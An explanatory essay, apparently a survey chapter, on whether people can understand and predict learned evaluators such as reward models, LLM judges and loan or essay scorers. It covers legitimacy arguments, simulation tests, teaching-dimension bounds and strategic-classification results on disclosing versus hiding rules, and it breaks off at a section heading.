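# Can people understand what a learned AI evaluator requires of them?

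## What a learned evaluator is and what it means to understand one

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects what people submit. Lenders use them to decide which loan applications to approve, testing companies use them to mark essays, and AI developers use them to grade a chatbot's answers during training. Developers build an evaluator by collecting past cases, with some record of how each turned out or which of two a person preferred, and fitting a model that gives matching judgements on new cases. The model's standard results from the data and the fitting, without anyone having written it. In most systems nobody could state that standard, even though essays and applications fail if they don't meet it.

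People who face an evaluator can try to find out what it requires by submitting things and studying the feedback, by studying a model from the operator that is simple enough to read, or by reading an explanation written by a language model. A person understands an evaluator to the extent that they can predict how it will judge a new case, so that is the test of whether any of these methods has worked.

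### Where the requirements come from

Reward models show most plainly how a standard can exist without a text. A reward model is a learned evaluator that gives a response a single number, and developers mostly use it to train chatbots, which they adjust towards answers that score well. To build one, they show annotators two responses to the same prompt and record which one each annotator prefers. They then adjust the model to make one quantity as small as possible across all the pairs. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, write it like this:

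$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the other one, and r the model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the annotator prefers y⁺. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A gap of 2 in favor of y⁺ gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, while a gap of 2 in favor of y⁻ gives a loss of 2.13. The usual way to build the model, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), is to take a finished language model and replace the part that produces words with a linear layer that outputs the score. The result can have from 350 million to about 70 billion parameters.

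Nothing in that line refers to honesty, politeness or length. The annotators presumably had reasons for their choices, but the data contain only the choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the reward as a latent quantity, which means it is never observed and has to be inferred from comparisons. If annotators favoured longer answers because those answers happened to contain more, a model that scores length may fit the pairs about as well as one that scores content. He and colleagues note that reward models can come to rely on superficial features. What the model has learned is spread across its parameters, so someone who opened the file would see only numbers.

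The loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* points out. A score of 3.1 therefore has no meaning by itself, and any pass mark has to be set some other way.

An LLM judge is a large language model used as an evaluator. Part of its standard is often written down as criteria, and it often gives a written reason for each score. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) used three such judges to score explanations of computer programs for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judges gave reasons for their scores and marked down text that was too technical. A rubric is a set of written criteria, sometimes weighted, from which a score is computed. Anyone can read a rubric, but the model still relies on what it learned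 to decide what counts as depth and how much is enough. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, makes a similar point about the first constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models, a list of written principles for training them. The principles overlapped and had no ranking, so the model did most of the interpreting and weighing.

Credit scorers and essay scorers can be readable or unreadable. If a lender fits a weighted sum of a few facts about the applicant, a loan officer can reproduce any decision by hand. This is a transparent model, one whose actual decision procedure is simple enough for a person to read and apply. Size matters as much as form, since Belle and Papantonis (2020) observe in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* that a very large number of simple rules is also too much for a person to follow. The same lender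 could instead fit a large neural network, but would then have to look for explanations after the fact. A concept bottleneck model sits between the two. It first scores named, human-readable concepts, such as an essay's clarity and its use of evidence, and then computes the verdict from those scores alone. People can inspect the second step, but the first is as much a product of learning as a reward model is.

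### Why the people judged need to know

One reason for wanting to know what a learned evaluator requires is the same as the reason for publishing laws. Lazar argues that laws shape what people do mostly through their own decisions to comply, so laws have to be public, interpretable and predictable, and people have to know how to comply. Lazar calls this publicity an accidental virtue of legal systems, which have it because secret laws would not work very well. An algorithmic system can work without it, because a platform can remove the forbidden option, or detect and penalise every breach, and people will conform whether or not they know the rule.

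The same goes for an evaluator. A loan model rejects applications just as effectively when the applicants don't know why. Running it therefore gives the lender no incentive to disclose anything, and someone has to add the disclosure deliberately and pay for it.

Lazar also separates rules, which specify the permitted behaviour precisely, from standards, which name a desirable quality and leave the judgement to an official. People tolerate official discretion because they can check that the official has proper authority, is reliable, and will answer for abuse. In his view, people have none of these assurances about a language model that governs by standards it has learned.

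In the earlier essay *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues for a more limited duty to explain than one might expect. Those who govern must follow clear rules that people know in advance, and a person who faces an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and reasons and mount a defence. But the duty to explain is owed mainly to the political community. Its members need enough explanation to establish that the power is legitimate and that the people using it have the authority to do so. They do not need the technical details of the model or an explanation of every decision. Lazar mentions only in a footnote that individuals should also be able to adjust their behaviour to the rules. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) builds on Lazar and takes a similar position. It treats opacity as a defect of legitimacy, but one that can be remedied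 without anyone being able to analyse each output in detail.

So the argument supports two kinds of understanding. A citizen or an auditor needs to know what sort of evidence the evaluator uses and whether it treats like cases alike, while an applicant needs to know what to change. The Australian Robodebt scheme illustrates the first kind. Its automated system sent thousands of people debt notices for supposed benefit overpayments. A class action later revealed that the system had averaged their incomes, using a rule that Lazar reports had been held unconstitutional in the 1990s. A court could condemn that rule once it came to light, but a reward model contains no such explicit rule for a court to find.

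Some people would give up understanding for accuracy. Most patients would choose a treatment that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine is a special case because trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the same outcome. A loan scorer only partly meets these conditions. The lender can check its predictions against repayments only for the loans it granted, and its interests differ from the applicant's. An essay scorer can be checked against little except other markers' scores. A second objection is that human officials are opaque too, since nobody really knows why a person decided as they did. Lazar answers that an institution can still show what procedure it followed and what evidence it used, even if its officials' private motives are unknown.

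The need is greatest where the evaluator is itself the rule, rather than a means of applying one. *Artificially Intelligent Regulation* (Cuéllar and Huq, 2022) describes hypothetical laws of this kind. A statute might define an adequate defence against money laundering as one that includes a particular learning tool, updated at the regulator's direction, and protect banks that use the tool from liability. An emissions standard might be an algorithm that sets targets for factories and revises them as companies and customers respond. A factory manager could not complain that the algorithm had misapplied the law, because there would be no separate legal text. To know what the law requires, the manager would have to know what the algorithm will output, which may change by next year, partly because of what other factories did.

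Cuéllar and Huq also see an advantage in this. A learning tool needs a cost function, a precise statement of which errors count and how much, so legislators would have to state their goals and trade-offs openly. This would help voters more than the regulated party. The training objective for reward models is also a cost function, and it is fully public, but a person who has memorised it still cannot predict a single score. Cuéllar and Huq say that the public has limited ability to understand such tools in advance, but add that the same is true of many existing laws. They suggest that such regulations include mechanisms to translate the standard into ordinary language.

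### One rejected application

A small invented case makes the differences between kinds of feedback concrete. Suppose a funder screens applications with a model that scores each one between 0 and 1 for clarity, evidence and length. An application passes if

0.5 × clarity + 0.3 × evidence + 0.2 × length ≥ 0.6

One application gets 0.6 for clarity, 0.4 for evidence and 0.8 for length. That makes 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.16 = 0.58, and the funder rejects it.

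| Criterion | Weight | Score | Points earned | Points lost | Score that would pass, others unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Evidence | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Length | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

Suppose first that the applicant receives only the evaluator's verdict, which is accept, reject, or at most a total score. If rejected, they learn that this application is on the wrong side of a line, but not where the line is or that length affects the result. With a total score of 0.58, they would also learn that they came close, if they know the pass mark.

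Scores for each criterion help more, but they can mislead. The applicant lost more points on clarity than on evidence, but evidence has the lowest score, so they would naturally conclude that it was the main problem. The three scores also average exactly 0.6, so an applicant who knows the pass mark and assumes that the criteria count equally would have expected to pass. From the rejection, they can tell that the criteria don't count equally, but not how much each one counts. Full fine-grained feedback shows which part or criterion gained or lost credit and by how much, so it would include the points as well as the scores. The applicant could then divide 0.30 by 0.6 to get the weight on clarity and do the same for the other two, so one letter is enough to work out every weight.

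The applicant can use the formula to work out every way to pass. For example, raising evidence to 0.5 brings the total to 0.61, and raising length to 1.0 brings it to 0.62. But the formula is useful only to someone who can guess what clarity score the next draft will get, and it doesn't include the model that scores clarity. Concept bottlenecks generally have this limitation.

Adding pages to report more results is legitimate, but adding padding is gaming, meaning a change that raises the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. The funder has a little protection because padding tends to hurt clarity. If clarity slips from 0.6 to 0.55, the padded version scores 0.595 and fails. But the same knowledge helps both honest applicants and those who game the score, which is why some operators would rather disclose nothing. Lazar lists this among the objections to a duty of explanation: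 some systems, including search engines, seem to need secrecy to work.

Finally, suppose the funder sends a generated explanation, a text in which a model states why the evaluator judged as it did: "Your application offers too little evidence for its claims." This is decent advice, since an applicant who follows it and raises evidence to 0.5 will pass. But the explanation is incomplete because it leaves out clarity and length. A reader who believed it would wrongly predict that a longer application with the same evidence must fail. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually determined the verdict, and this one is partly faithful. A letter that blamed a lack of novelty would read just as smoothly but would not be faithful at all, because novelty is not in the formula. The applicant cannot tell from reading the two letters which is more faithful. One response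 is explanation training, in which developers train a model to write better explanations and reward it either for matching the evaluator's behaviour, as He and colleagues do, or for helping readers.

### Prediction as the test of understanding

The tests researchers use for this go back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), in which Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that the field judged interpretability on a "you'll know it when you see it" basis. In one of these tests, forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output. For example, a second application to the same funder might score 0.8 for clarity, 0.5 for evidence and 0.3 for length. Someone who knows the formula computes 0.61 and predicts a pass, while someone who weights the criteria equally gets 0.53 and predicts a rejection.

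Counterfactual simulation starts from a case whose outcome is known and asks about an altered version. It has two forms. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask the person what would have to change to get the desired output. More recent work, including *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), presents the altered case and asks for the new output. The first is the question a rejected applicant would ask, but a person can answer it knowing only one way to get the desired output, such as adding evidence, without knowing how length affects the result. The second can reveal that gap if the tester varies the length.

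Both tests are easy to run badly. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) points out that forward simulation is trivial with many explanation methods, because the explanation reveals the output. A letter that begins "We are rejecting your application because" does this, so people should be tested on cases for which they have no letter. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) measures precision as the share of altered cases in which the person's prediction matches the model's actual output, excluding cases about which the explanation implies nothing. A vague or narrow explanation can therefore score well while covering almost no cases, so precision should be reported with a measure of how wide a range of cases the explanation covers.

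People may also be able to predict some of an evaluator's decisions without an explanation. Most rejected applicants have seen other applications succeed or fail and have formed some idea of the pattern. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore tests people in two phases, to see whether their predictions improve after they read the explanations. In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie distinguished three grades of machine learning, the highest of which calls for the same kind of comparison. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes the three grades. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner also teaches what it has learned to a human, who then performs better than someone who studied the training data alone.

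Michie's criterion had no agreed measure for decades. Muggleton and colleagues took theirs from the reading comprehension tests that schools give to children: let people study a definition briefly, take it away, and record how accurately they classify new examples drawn at random. Ai and colleagues write the resulting comparison as a difference between two groups:

E = (mean score on new cases after machine explanation) − (mean score on new cases after self-study)

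The self-study group gets the examples and no explanation. If its members judge 70% of new cases correctly and the other group judges 80% correctly, E is 0.10. The machine can be called ultra-strong only if E is positive and statistically significant. E can also be negative. In experiments by Ai (2020), reported in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, people given some explanations did worse than people who studied alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) concludes that the quality of an explanation is an empirical question on Michie's criterion, and adds that an explanation suited to a mathematician may not suit a biologist.

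The measure needs one adjustment for an evaluator. Michie had in mind a machine that has discovered something true, so that a person who learns it gets better at the task. With an evaluator, the right answer on each new case is whatever the evaluator outputs, even if that output is wrong. In forward simulation, Doshi-Velez and Kim likewise ask for the model's output "regardless of the true output". If an essay scorer gives a high mark to a long and empty essay, a student who predicts that mark understands the scorer better than a teacher who predicts the low mark the essay deserves. Belle and Papantonis make a similar distinction for simplified stand-ins for an opaque model: fidelity is how well the stand-in captures the model, and accuracy is how well it predicts unseen examples. A stand-in that corrected the evaluator's mistakes would gain accuracy but lose fidelity, and an applicant who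 relied on it would fail to anticipate those mistakes.

Understanding a model also differs from agreeing with it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) calls a model comprehensible if people make few errors when they apply it to new cases, justifiable if it fits what they already know, and plausible if they find it convincing. It gives the example of a model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling temperatures on even-numbered ones, which anyone can apply perfectly even though nobody should believe it. The paper also reports nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people about rules learned in four domains. People showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two domains they preferred longer ones. The study did not test whether people could apply the rules they liked, but it gives little reason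 to treat a rule's appeal as a sign that people can use it.

Trust and understanding do not always go together. An applicant may trust the funder's model without being able to predict anything it does, and one who has worked out that padding can turn a rejection into a pass may trust it less as a result. People can also feel that they understand something when they don't. Lazar requires that understanding be justified, and gives the example of QAnon followers, who feel that they understand American politics. Researchers who ask applicants whether an explanation was clear are recording that feeling, and can only find out whether it was warranted by having applicants predict the model's decisions on new cases.

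## Theory: how much verdicts, detailed feedback and disclosure can teach

An accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit of information. This sets a minimum on the number of trials a person needs before they can predict an evaluator perfectly. Suppose they know that the evaluator follows one of N candidate rules. After m verdicts they have a sequence of m yeses and noes, and only 2ᵐ such sequences exist. If N is larger than 2ᵐ, at least two candidates lead to the same sequence, and the person can't tell which of them is in force. To be certain of finding the rule, they therefore need

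$$2^m \ge N, \quad \text{that is,} \quad m \ge \log_2 N$$

The bound holds no matter how cleverly the person uses earlier verdicts to choose each submission. It is a worst-case bound, so a lucky guesser can finish sooner.

### Twenty possible criteria

Suppose a funder has 20 possible criteria, such as a budget table, a risk register and a letter of support. It accepts any application that meets every criterion in a subset that applicants don't know. The subset can be any combination, including none or all of the criteria, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 candidate rules and an applicant needs at least 20 trials to identify the right one.

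The applicant can find out which criteria are required by removing them one at a time. They start with an accepted application that meets all 20 criteria, take out the budget table and resubmit it. If the funder still accepts the application, the table is unnecessary; if not, it is required. The applicant then puts the table back and tests the next criterion the same way. After 20 trials they know which criteria are required, and no other method can guarantee this in fewer trials. If the accepted application had met only 12 criteria, 12 trials would be enough, because its acceptance already shows that the other eight are unnecessary.

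Prior knowledge shortens the search. If an applicant knows that exactly three criteria are required, there are only 1,140 possible sets, and the minimum falls to 11 trials. Removing criteria in blocks takes at most 15. The applicant starts by removing the first ten criteria on the list. If the funder rejects the result, they remove only the first five in the next trial. Otherwise, they remove the first fifteen. Halving the range in this way finds the first required criterion in at most five trials, and two more searches find the others.

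More detailed feedback helps more than a better search strategy. If each reply can take k values instead of two, the minimum number of trials drops to log N in base k. A funder that reported only the number of unmet requirements would have 21 possible replies, and the minimum for the full problem would fall from 20 trials to five. If each rejection names one unmet requirement, the applicant can start with an application that meets no criteria and add whatever the letter names. With three required criteria, the fourth application passes. If the rejection names every unmet requirement, the applicant learns the whole subset from the first application. This is consistent with the counting bound, because such a letter can take 2²⁰ different forms, which lowers the minimum to one trial.

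An applicant can also learn far less than one bit from a verdict. Suppose the evaluator accepts only one exact combination of the 20 features, and the applicant has never seen an accepted case. The number of candidates is the same as before, so the counting bound still gives 20. But each rejection now eliminates only one candidate, so in the worst case the applicant needs 1,048,575 trials, which would take 287 years at ten a day. The earlier search was fast partly because of the accepted application and partly because of the assumption that meeting an extra criterion never hurts.

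A person can also learn by watching other people's cases. In the halving algorithm, described in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024), the observer predicts each verdict by a majority vote among the candidate rules that still fit, then discards the candidates that turn out wrong. Every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so someone who starts with 2²⁰ candidates makes at most 20 mistakes, however many cases they watch. This holds even for the combination lock, where the observer predicts rejection until someone happens to pass. Predicting verdicts well is sometimes much easier than finding out how to pass.

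### Examples chosen by someone who knows the rule

A teacher who knows the rule can choose more informative cases than an applicant would find alone. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measured how much this can help. They call a set of labelled examples a teaching sequence for a rule if that rule is the only candidate that fits all of them. The teaching dimension of a set of candidates C is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever rule is hardest to teach:

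$$\mathrm{td}(C) = \max_{c \in C} \; \min_{\tau \in T(c)} |\tau|$$

Here T(c) contains all the teaching sequences for rule c, and |τ| is the number of examples in one of them.

For rules like the funder's, with n possible criteria of which r are required, the teacher needs min(r + 1, n) examples. If 3 of the 20 criteria are required, the teacher needs four. The first is an accepted application that meets only the three required criteria, which proves that the other 17 are unnecessary. The other three are rejected applications, each lacking a different one of the three required criteria. No shorter sequence works, because without an accepted example the learner can't rule out that all 20 criteria are required, and each rejected example can prove the need for only one criterion.

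Four verdicts can pick out one rule among 1,140, even though they have only 16 possible outcomes. The counting bound doesn't apply because the teacher chose the cases knowing the rule, so the choice of cases also carries information. Goldman and Kearns exclude prearranged codes, such as an agreement that the first example spells out the rule, by requiring the sequence to work for any learner whose conclusion fits the examples. A learner who could trust the teacher to show an acceptable application with nothing unnecessary in it would need only the first of the four examples. The teacher might be the operator or an AI assistant that picks examples. Later experiments try the second arrangement with people.

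With the combination lock, a teacher needs only one example, the accepted combination, instead of a million trials. But if the evaluator might accept nothing, a teacher can prove that it does only by showing that it rejects all 1,048,576 combinations, since any combination left out might be the exception. Goldman and Kearns describe the reverse situation, in which an evaluator accepts either everything or everything except one case. Examples alone can't prove that there is no exception unless they cover every case. Yet a person who assumed there was none would be wrong about at most one case in a million, and would get a nearly perfect score on a test of randomly drawn cases.

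Several other kinds of rule can also be taught with few examples. If an evaluator requires each of d numerical features to fall within a range, such as a length between 500 and 800 words, 2 + 2d examples are enough. Two are accepted cases at opposite corners of the permitted region, and the rest are rejected cases, each just outside a different boundary. However, Goldman and Kearns show that finding the shortest teaching sequence is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time.

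Some rules are short to write down but impossible in practice to teach through examples. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, proved this for monotone formulae, which combine criteria with "and" and "or", so meeting an extra criterion never hurts. Teaching a formula of moderate length can require a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of criteria. If an evaluator uses such a formula, an operator who wants people to know the exact rule would do better to publish the formula than example cases.

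### What the limits take for granted

All these results assume that a person remembers every verdict and draws every valid conclusion from it. Removing one criterion at a time requires little more than a checklist, but taking the majority vote could require keeping track of a million candidates.

They also assume that the same submission always gets the same verdict. If one verdict in ten is wrong at random, the chance that all 20 trials give the right answer is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Submitting each version five times and going by the majority raises the chance to 84%, but it takes 100 submissions. The evaluator must also stay fixed. In the emissions scheme that Cuéllar and Huq imagined, the standard changes as factories respond to it, so a careful set of trials might reveal a standard that no longer applies.

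The strongest assumption is that the person has a list of candidate rules that includes the true one. With a learned evaluator, nobody can write such a list in terms of criteria. One could list every possible setting of the parameters, but a reward model with 350 million parameters stored at 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 5.6 billion settings. If they all behaved differently, identifying the model would take at least 5.6 billion verdicts. Many settings behave alike, so the true figure is lower, but exact identification is still not a sensible goal. A realistic goal is to predict the model's verdicts in most of the cases that come up, which takes far fewer examples if a simple rule approximates the model well.

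### When applicants respond to the rule

The risk of gaming gives operators a reason to withhold even a rule that is easy to teach. Research on this problem goes by the name of strategic classification. The operator publishes a rule f. An applicant with features x can change them to u at a cost c(x, u), and the operator sees only the altered features. In the version that Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, use, acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant and rejection −1, so they will pay up to 2 to turn one into the other. They choose

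$$\Delta_f(x) = \arg\max_u \,\big[f(u) - c(x,u)\big]$$

The operator's error is the share of applicants for whom the verdict on the altered features differs from h(x), their true status:

$$\mathrm{err}(f) = P\big[h(x) \ne f(\Delta_f(x))\big]$$

An operator who publishes a threshold can allow for gaming by raising it. Suppose an exam is meant to pass candidates who would score 50 or more without cramming, and cramming can add up to 10 marks without making anyone more qualified. If the published pass mark is 50, anyone who would otherwise score 40 or more can pass. Raising it to 60 means that all the qualified candidates can pass and no one else can, but those who would otherwise score between 50 and 60 have to cram. Researchers call the extra effort required of qualified people the social burden.

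Cramming is pure gaming, and much of the theory treats every change people make that way. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) separates this work from models in which some changes are real improvements. For example, opening extra credit cards may raise a borrower's credit score without making them more reliable, while paying off old debts raises the score and makes them more reliable. An operator has little to fear from disclosing a rule that rewards only real improvement.

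### The price of opacity

Now suppose that the examiner keeps the pass mark of 60 but doesn't announce it, and candidates estimate it from past results. If they estimate 59, everyone who crams stops at 59 and fails, and those who would have scored 59 anyway don't cram. This one-mark mistake causes every qualified candidate between 50 and 60 to fail. If 15% of candidates are in that range, the examiner's error rises from zero to 15%. An estimate of 61 does much less damage, since only those between 50 and 51 give up. Candidates could protect themselves by aiming a few marks above their estimate, but those near 50 can't get much above 60 even by cramming.

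Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the error when applicants respond to an estimate f̂, minus the error when they respond to the rule itself:

$$\mathrm{POP} = \mathrm{err}(f,\hat f) - \mathrm{err}(f,f)$$

They prove that the price is positive, so that hiding the rule raises the operator's error, whenever

$$P(x \in E) > 2\,\mathrm{err}(f^*,f^*) + 2\varepsilon_1$$

E is the set of applicants whose verdict depends on whether the rule is public, f* is the best possible published rule, and ε₁ is how much more error the operator's actual rule would have than f* if published. The right-hand side is therefore twice the error of the operator's rule when public. Suppose that error is 5%. In this model, everyone in E would pass under a public rule and fails under a hidden one. Some of these rejections are correct because they keep out unqualified people who would have gamed the public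 rule. But the public rule would wrongly accept each of those people, so they can make up at most 5% of applicants. If E contains more than 10% of applicants, most people in E must be qualified, and secrecy causes more errors than it prevents.

The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. The price can also be negative, when most people in E are unqualified.

Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, to estimate how much hiding a decision rule reduces a lender's accuracy. They treated the site's own risk ratings as the truth and simulated applicants who could alter six features, such as available credit and card use. Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few past decisions, and still by about 4 when each had seen 4,096. These results show what the model implies for realistic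 data, and real applicants might behave differently.

Applicants in the simulation also did better or worse depending on whom they knew. In one version, they saw only the results of people within two links of them on Prosper's social network. One applicant would have been approved without changing anything, but nearly all their contacts had been refused, so the applicant concluded that they had to change something, and the change led to a refusal. Another could have passed with reasonable effort but overestimated the effort needed and didn't try.

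The operator loses here because it designed its rule for applicants who know the rule, then didn't disclose it. If the operator could predict applicants' mistaken estimates of the rule, it could allow for those too, and Ghalme and colleagues show that the usual learning guarantees would then hold again. They consider this case less realistic.

### When the operator is still learning

Most operators revise their rules as cases come in. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, compared revealing such changing rules with hiding them. They assume that applicants who can't see the current rule know all the earlier ones, much as students know the cut-off scores of past years, and respond to a weighted average of them. Each older rule counts γ times as much as the next newer one, so when γ is near 0 only the most recent of these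 rules matters, and when it is near 1 much older rules still count.

| | Operator's worst-case number of mistakes |
|---|---|
| Current rule revealed | of order k_out × d |
| Current rule hidden | at most of order k_out × d × k_in / (1 − γ), up to a logarithmic factor |

In the table, d is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that even the best possible learner can be forced to make if nobody alters their features. k_out is the largest number of versions of themselves that any applicant can present, and k_in is the largest number of kinds of applicant who can end up looking the same.

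The factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9, comes from the applicants' memory. Even after the operator has found a perfect rule, applicants keep preparing for the old ones, and the operator keeps misjudging them until the old rules fade from their memory. The factor k_in comes from information the operator loses when the rule is hidden. Applicants who can see that they have no chance leave their features alone, so the operator learns their true features. If they can't see the rule, they may alter their features in the hope of being accepted, and the operator can't tell which of the k_in kinds of applicant it has just rejected.

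Shao and colleagues also prove that each factor is unavoidable in some cases. They don't show that both can apply in full at once, so a fifty-fold increase with γ = 0.9 and k_in = 5 is consistent with the theory but unproven. If there are few candidate rules, a cautious operator can also keep its mistakes in proportion to their number. The bounds cover only operators that don't randomise, and they assume that some candidate rule would judge everyone correctly.

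Ahmadi and colleagues show that keeping a rule secret can lead to more mistakes even when the operator draws the rule at random for each applicant. If applicants know only the probabilities, the operator can be forced to make more mistakes than the best fixed rule would, and the excess grows in proportion to the number of applicants. If each applicant sees the drawn rule before responding, the operator can make the excess shrink towards zero as a share of all cases.

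### Releasing part of the rule

Operators can also publish partial information about their rules. A lender might list the factors it considers without their weights. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models this as releasing a set of possible rules that must include the true one. Applicants start with beliefs about how likely each rule is, drop the rules outside the set, and weigh their chance of passing against the effort or money needed to change.

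The exam shows why this can work. Suppose that regulations fix the pass mark at 55, that passing is worth the effort of cramming for 10 extra marks, and that candidates think any pass mark from 45 to 65 is equally likely. If the examiner announces 55, everyone who would score above 45 without cramming passes, including unqualified candidates between 45 and 50. If the examiner announces nothing, each extra mark raises a candidate's chance of passing by only one in 20 but takes effort equal to a tenth of what passing is worth, so nobody crams and qualified candidates between 50 and 55 fail. Suppose instead that the examiner announces that the pass mark is between 52 and 60. Each extra mark within that range raises the chance of passing by one in eight, which is more than the tenth it takes in effort, so anyone who starts cramming will continue to 60. Only candidates above 50 find that worthwhile,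 so exactly the qualified candidates pass.

This accuracy requires more work from the candidates. Those who could have passed with 55 now work to reach 60, and some cram who would have passed anyway. An examiner free to move the pass mark could have got the same result by announcing 60. Partial release is more useful when the rule can't be made stricter. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the scale ends at the pass mark, and partial release raises accuracy from 55% to 100%. But the example works because applicants are 90% sure of a pass mark that is too low. About 45% of them make the effort to reach it, and all of those fail. The set that the operator releases also contains only the two rules that applicants already thought possible, so releasing it has the same effect as releasing nothing.

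*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) assumes more cautious applicants, who change their features only if they will then pass under every rule in the released set. Under the funding formula from the first section, 0.5 × clarity + 0.3 × evidence + 0.2 × length ≥ 0.6, the rejected application scored 0.6 for clarity, 0.4 for evidence and 0.8 for length. It could have passed by raising evidence to 0.47 or length to 0.9. If the funder says that the weights are either these or 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, padding no longer guarantees success, because even the maximum length gives only 0.54 under the second set. But a cautious applicant now has to raise evidence to 0.56 rather than 0.47.

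If the rule is fixed, adding possibilities to the released set never reduces the burden on qualified people. Hikri and Rosenfeld point out that it can if the operator may also choose a new rule, since a vaguer announcement can allow a more lenient one. They find that accuracy is generally highest somewhere between full disclosure and full ambiguity. In some cases, a weighted sum with a well-chosen ambiguous set is more accurate than any weighted sum would be if nobody altered their features. Their experiments use simulated applicants. They leave it to a regulator to limit how vague the operator may be.

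### Unequal effects

The same announcement can help one group more than another. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) compares two groups, one of which can change its features more easily. Everyone sees the weights of a scoring rule with random noise added, and the operator controls the amount of noise.

If people treat the noisy weights as the true ones, the group that can change more easily gains more points on average at every noise level. But it also puts more effort into changes that turn out to be useless, and with enough noise it ends up worse off than the other group once effort is counted. In the example that Avasarala and colleagues plot, where the true weights are 1 and 0.5, the two groups are equally well off when the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.67. If people instead combine the noisy weights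 with what they already believed, the gap between the groups stays within limits and is often smallest at an intermediate level of noise.

This is a weak argument for vagueness. In the face-value case, both groups do best with full information, so noise narrows the gap by making everyone worse off. Groups may also start with different knowledge. Salaried borrowers may know how a lender treats steady income, while gig workers know how it treats irregular earnings. When the group with lower costs also knows more, it gains more points at every level of disclosure.

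### The case for secrecy

The best formal argument for secrecy depends on which errors an operator wants to avoid. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a rule has a single pass mark, set at or above the level that truly separates qualified people from the rest, releasing nothing never lets in more unqualified people than full disclosure does. A lender that loses far more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one could therefore reasonably keep its rule secret. They also prove that full disclosure rejects the fewest qualified people of any policy. Accuracy alone can't settle the dispute, because it is partly about who should bear the errors.

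The usual objection to secrecy is that it doesn't last. Hardt and colleagues, whose 2016 paper helped to found the field, warned that "information about a classifier may leak" (quoted by Ghalme and colleagues), and that outsiders can often learn it from outcomes. In Germany, volunteers donated their records to a project that tried to reconstruct the secret credit score of the agency SCHUFA. A rule with 20 possible criteria takes 20 well-planned trials to learn, so the counting results suggest that a consultant with many clients could learn it but a person applying for one loan could not. Secrecy would then protect the lender mainly from individual applicants, who are the least able to game the rule.

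The results in favour of disclosure are also limited to rules designed for applicants who know them. If an operator published an existing model trained on people who did not know what it rewarded, the model's accuracy might collapse. An experiment with phone users in Kenya, covered later, used real payments to test how people respond to such rules. The theory also assumes that applicants can work out their best response, which they may not be able to do even with a truthful list of possible rules. Cohen and colleagues show that with n possible rules of arbitrary form, the effort of finding the best response can grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ. The problem is manageable when the rules are weighted sums of a few features.

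## Benchmark tests: what a readable evaluator costs in accuracy

An operator can publish its evaluator's rule only if the evaluator follows one that people can read. Most learned evaluators don't, so an operator that wants to disclose its rule has to build a different evaluator, which may be less accurate. Researchers estimate the drop in accuracy with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of cases with known answers. For a reward model, a typical case is a prompt with two responses, and the answer is the response that people preferred. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the evaluator picks that response, so guessing would score 50%. For a grader, the answer is a human marker's score. Researchers compare the readable evaluator with an opaque baseline, a model that predicts the score directly from the text.

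### Building a readable reward model

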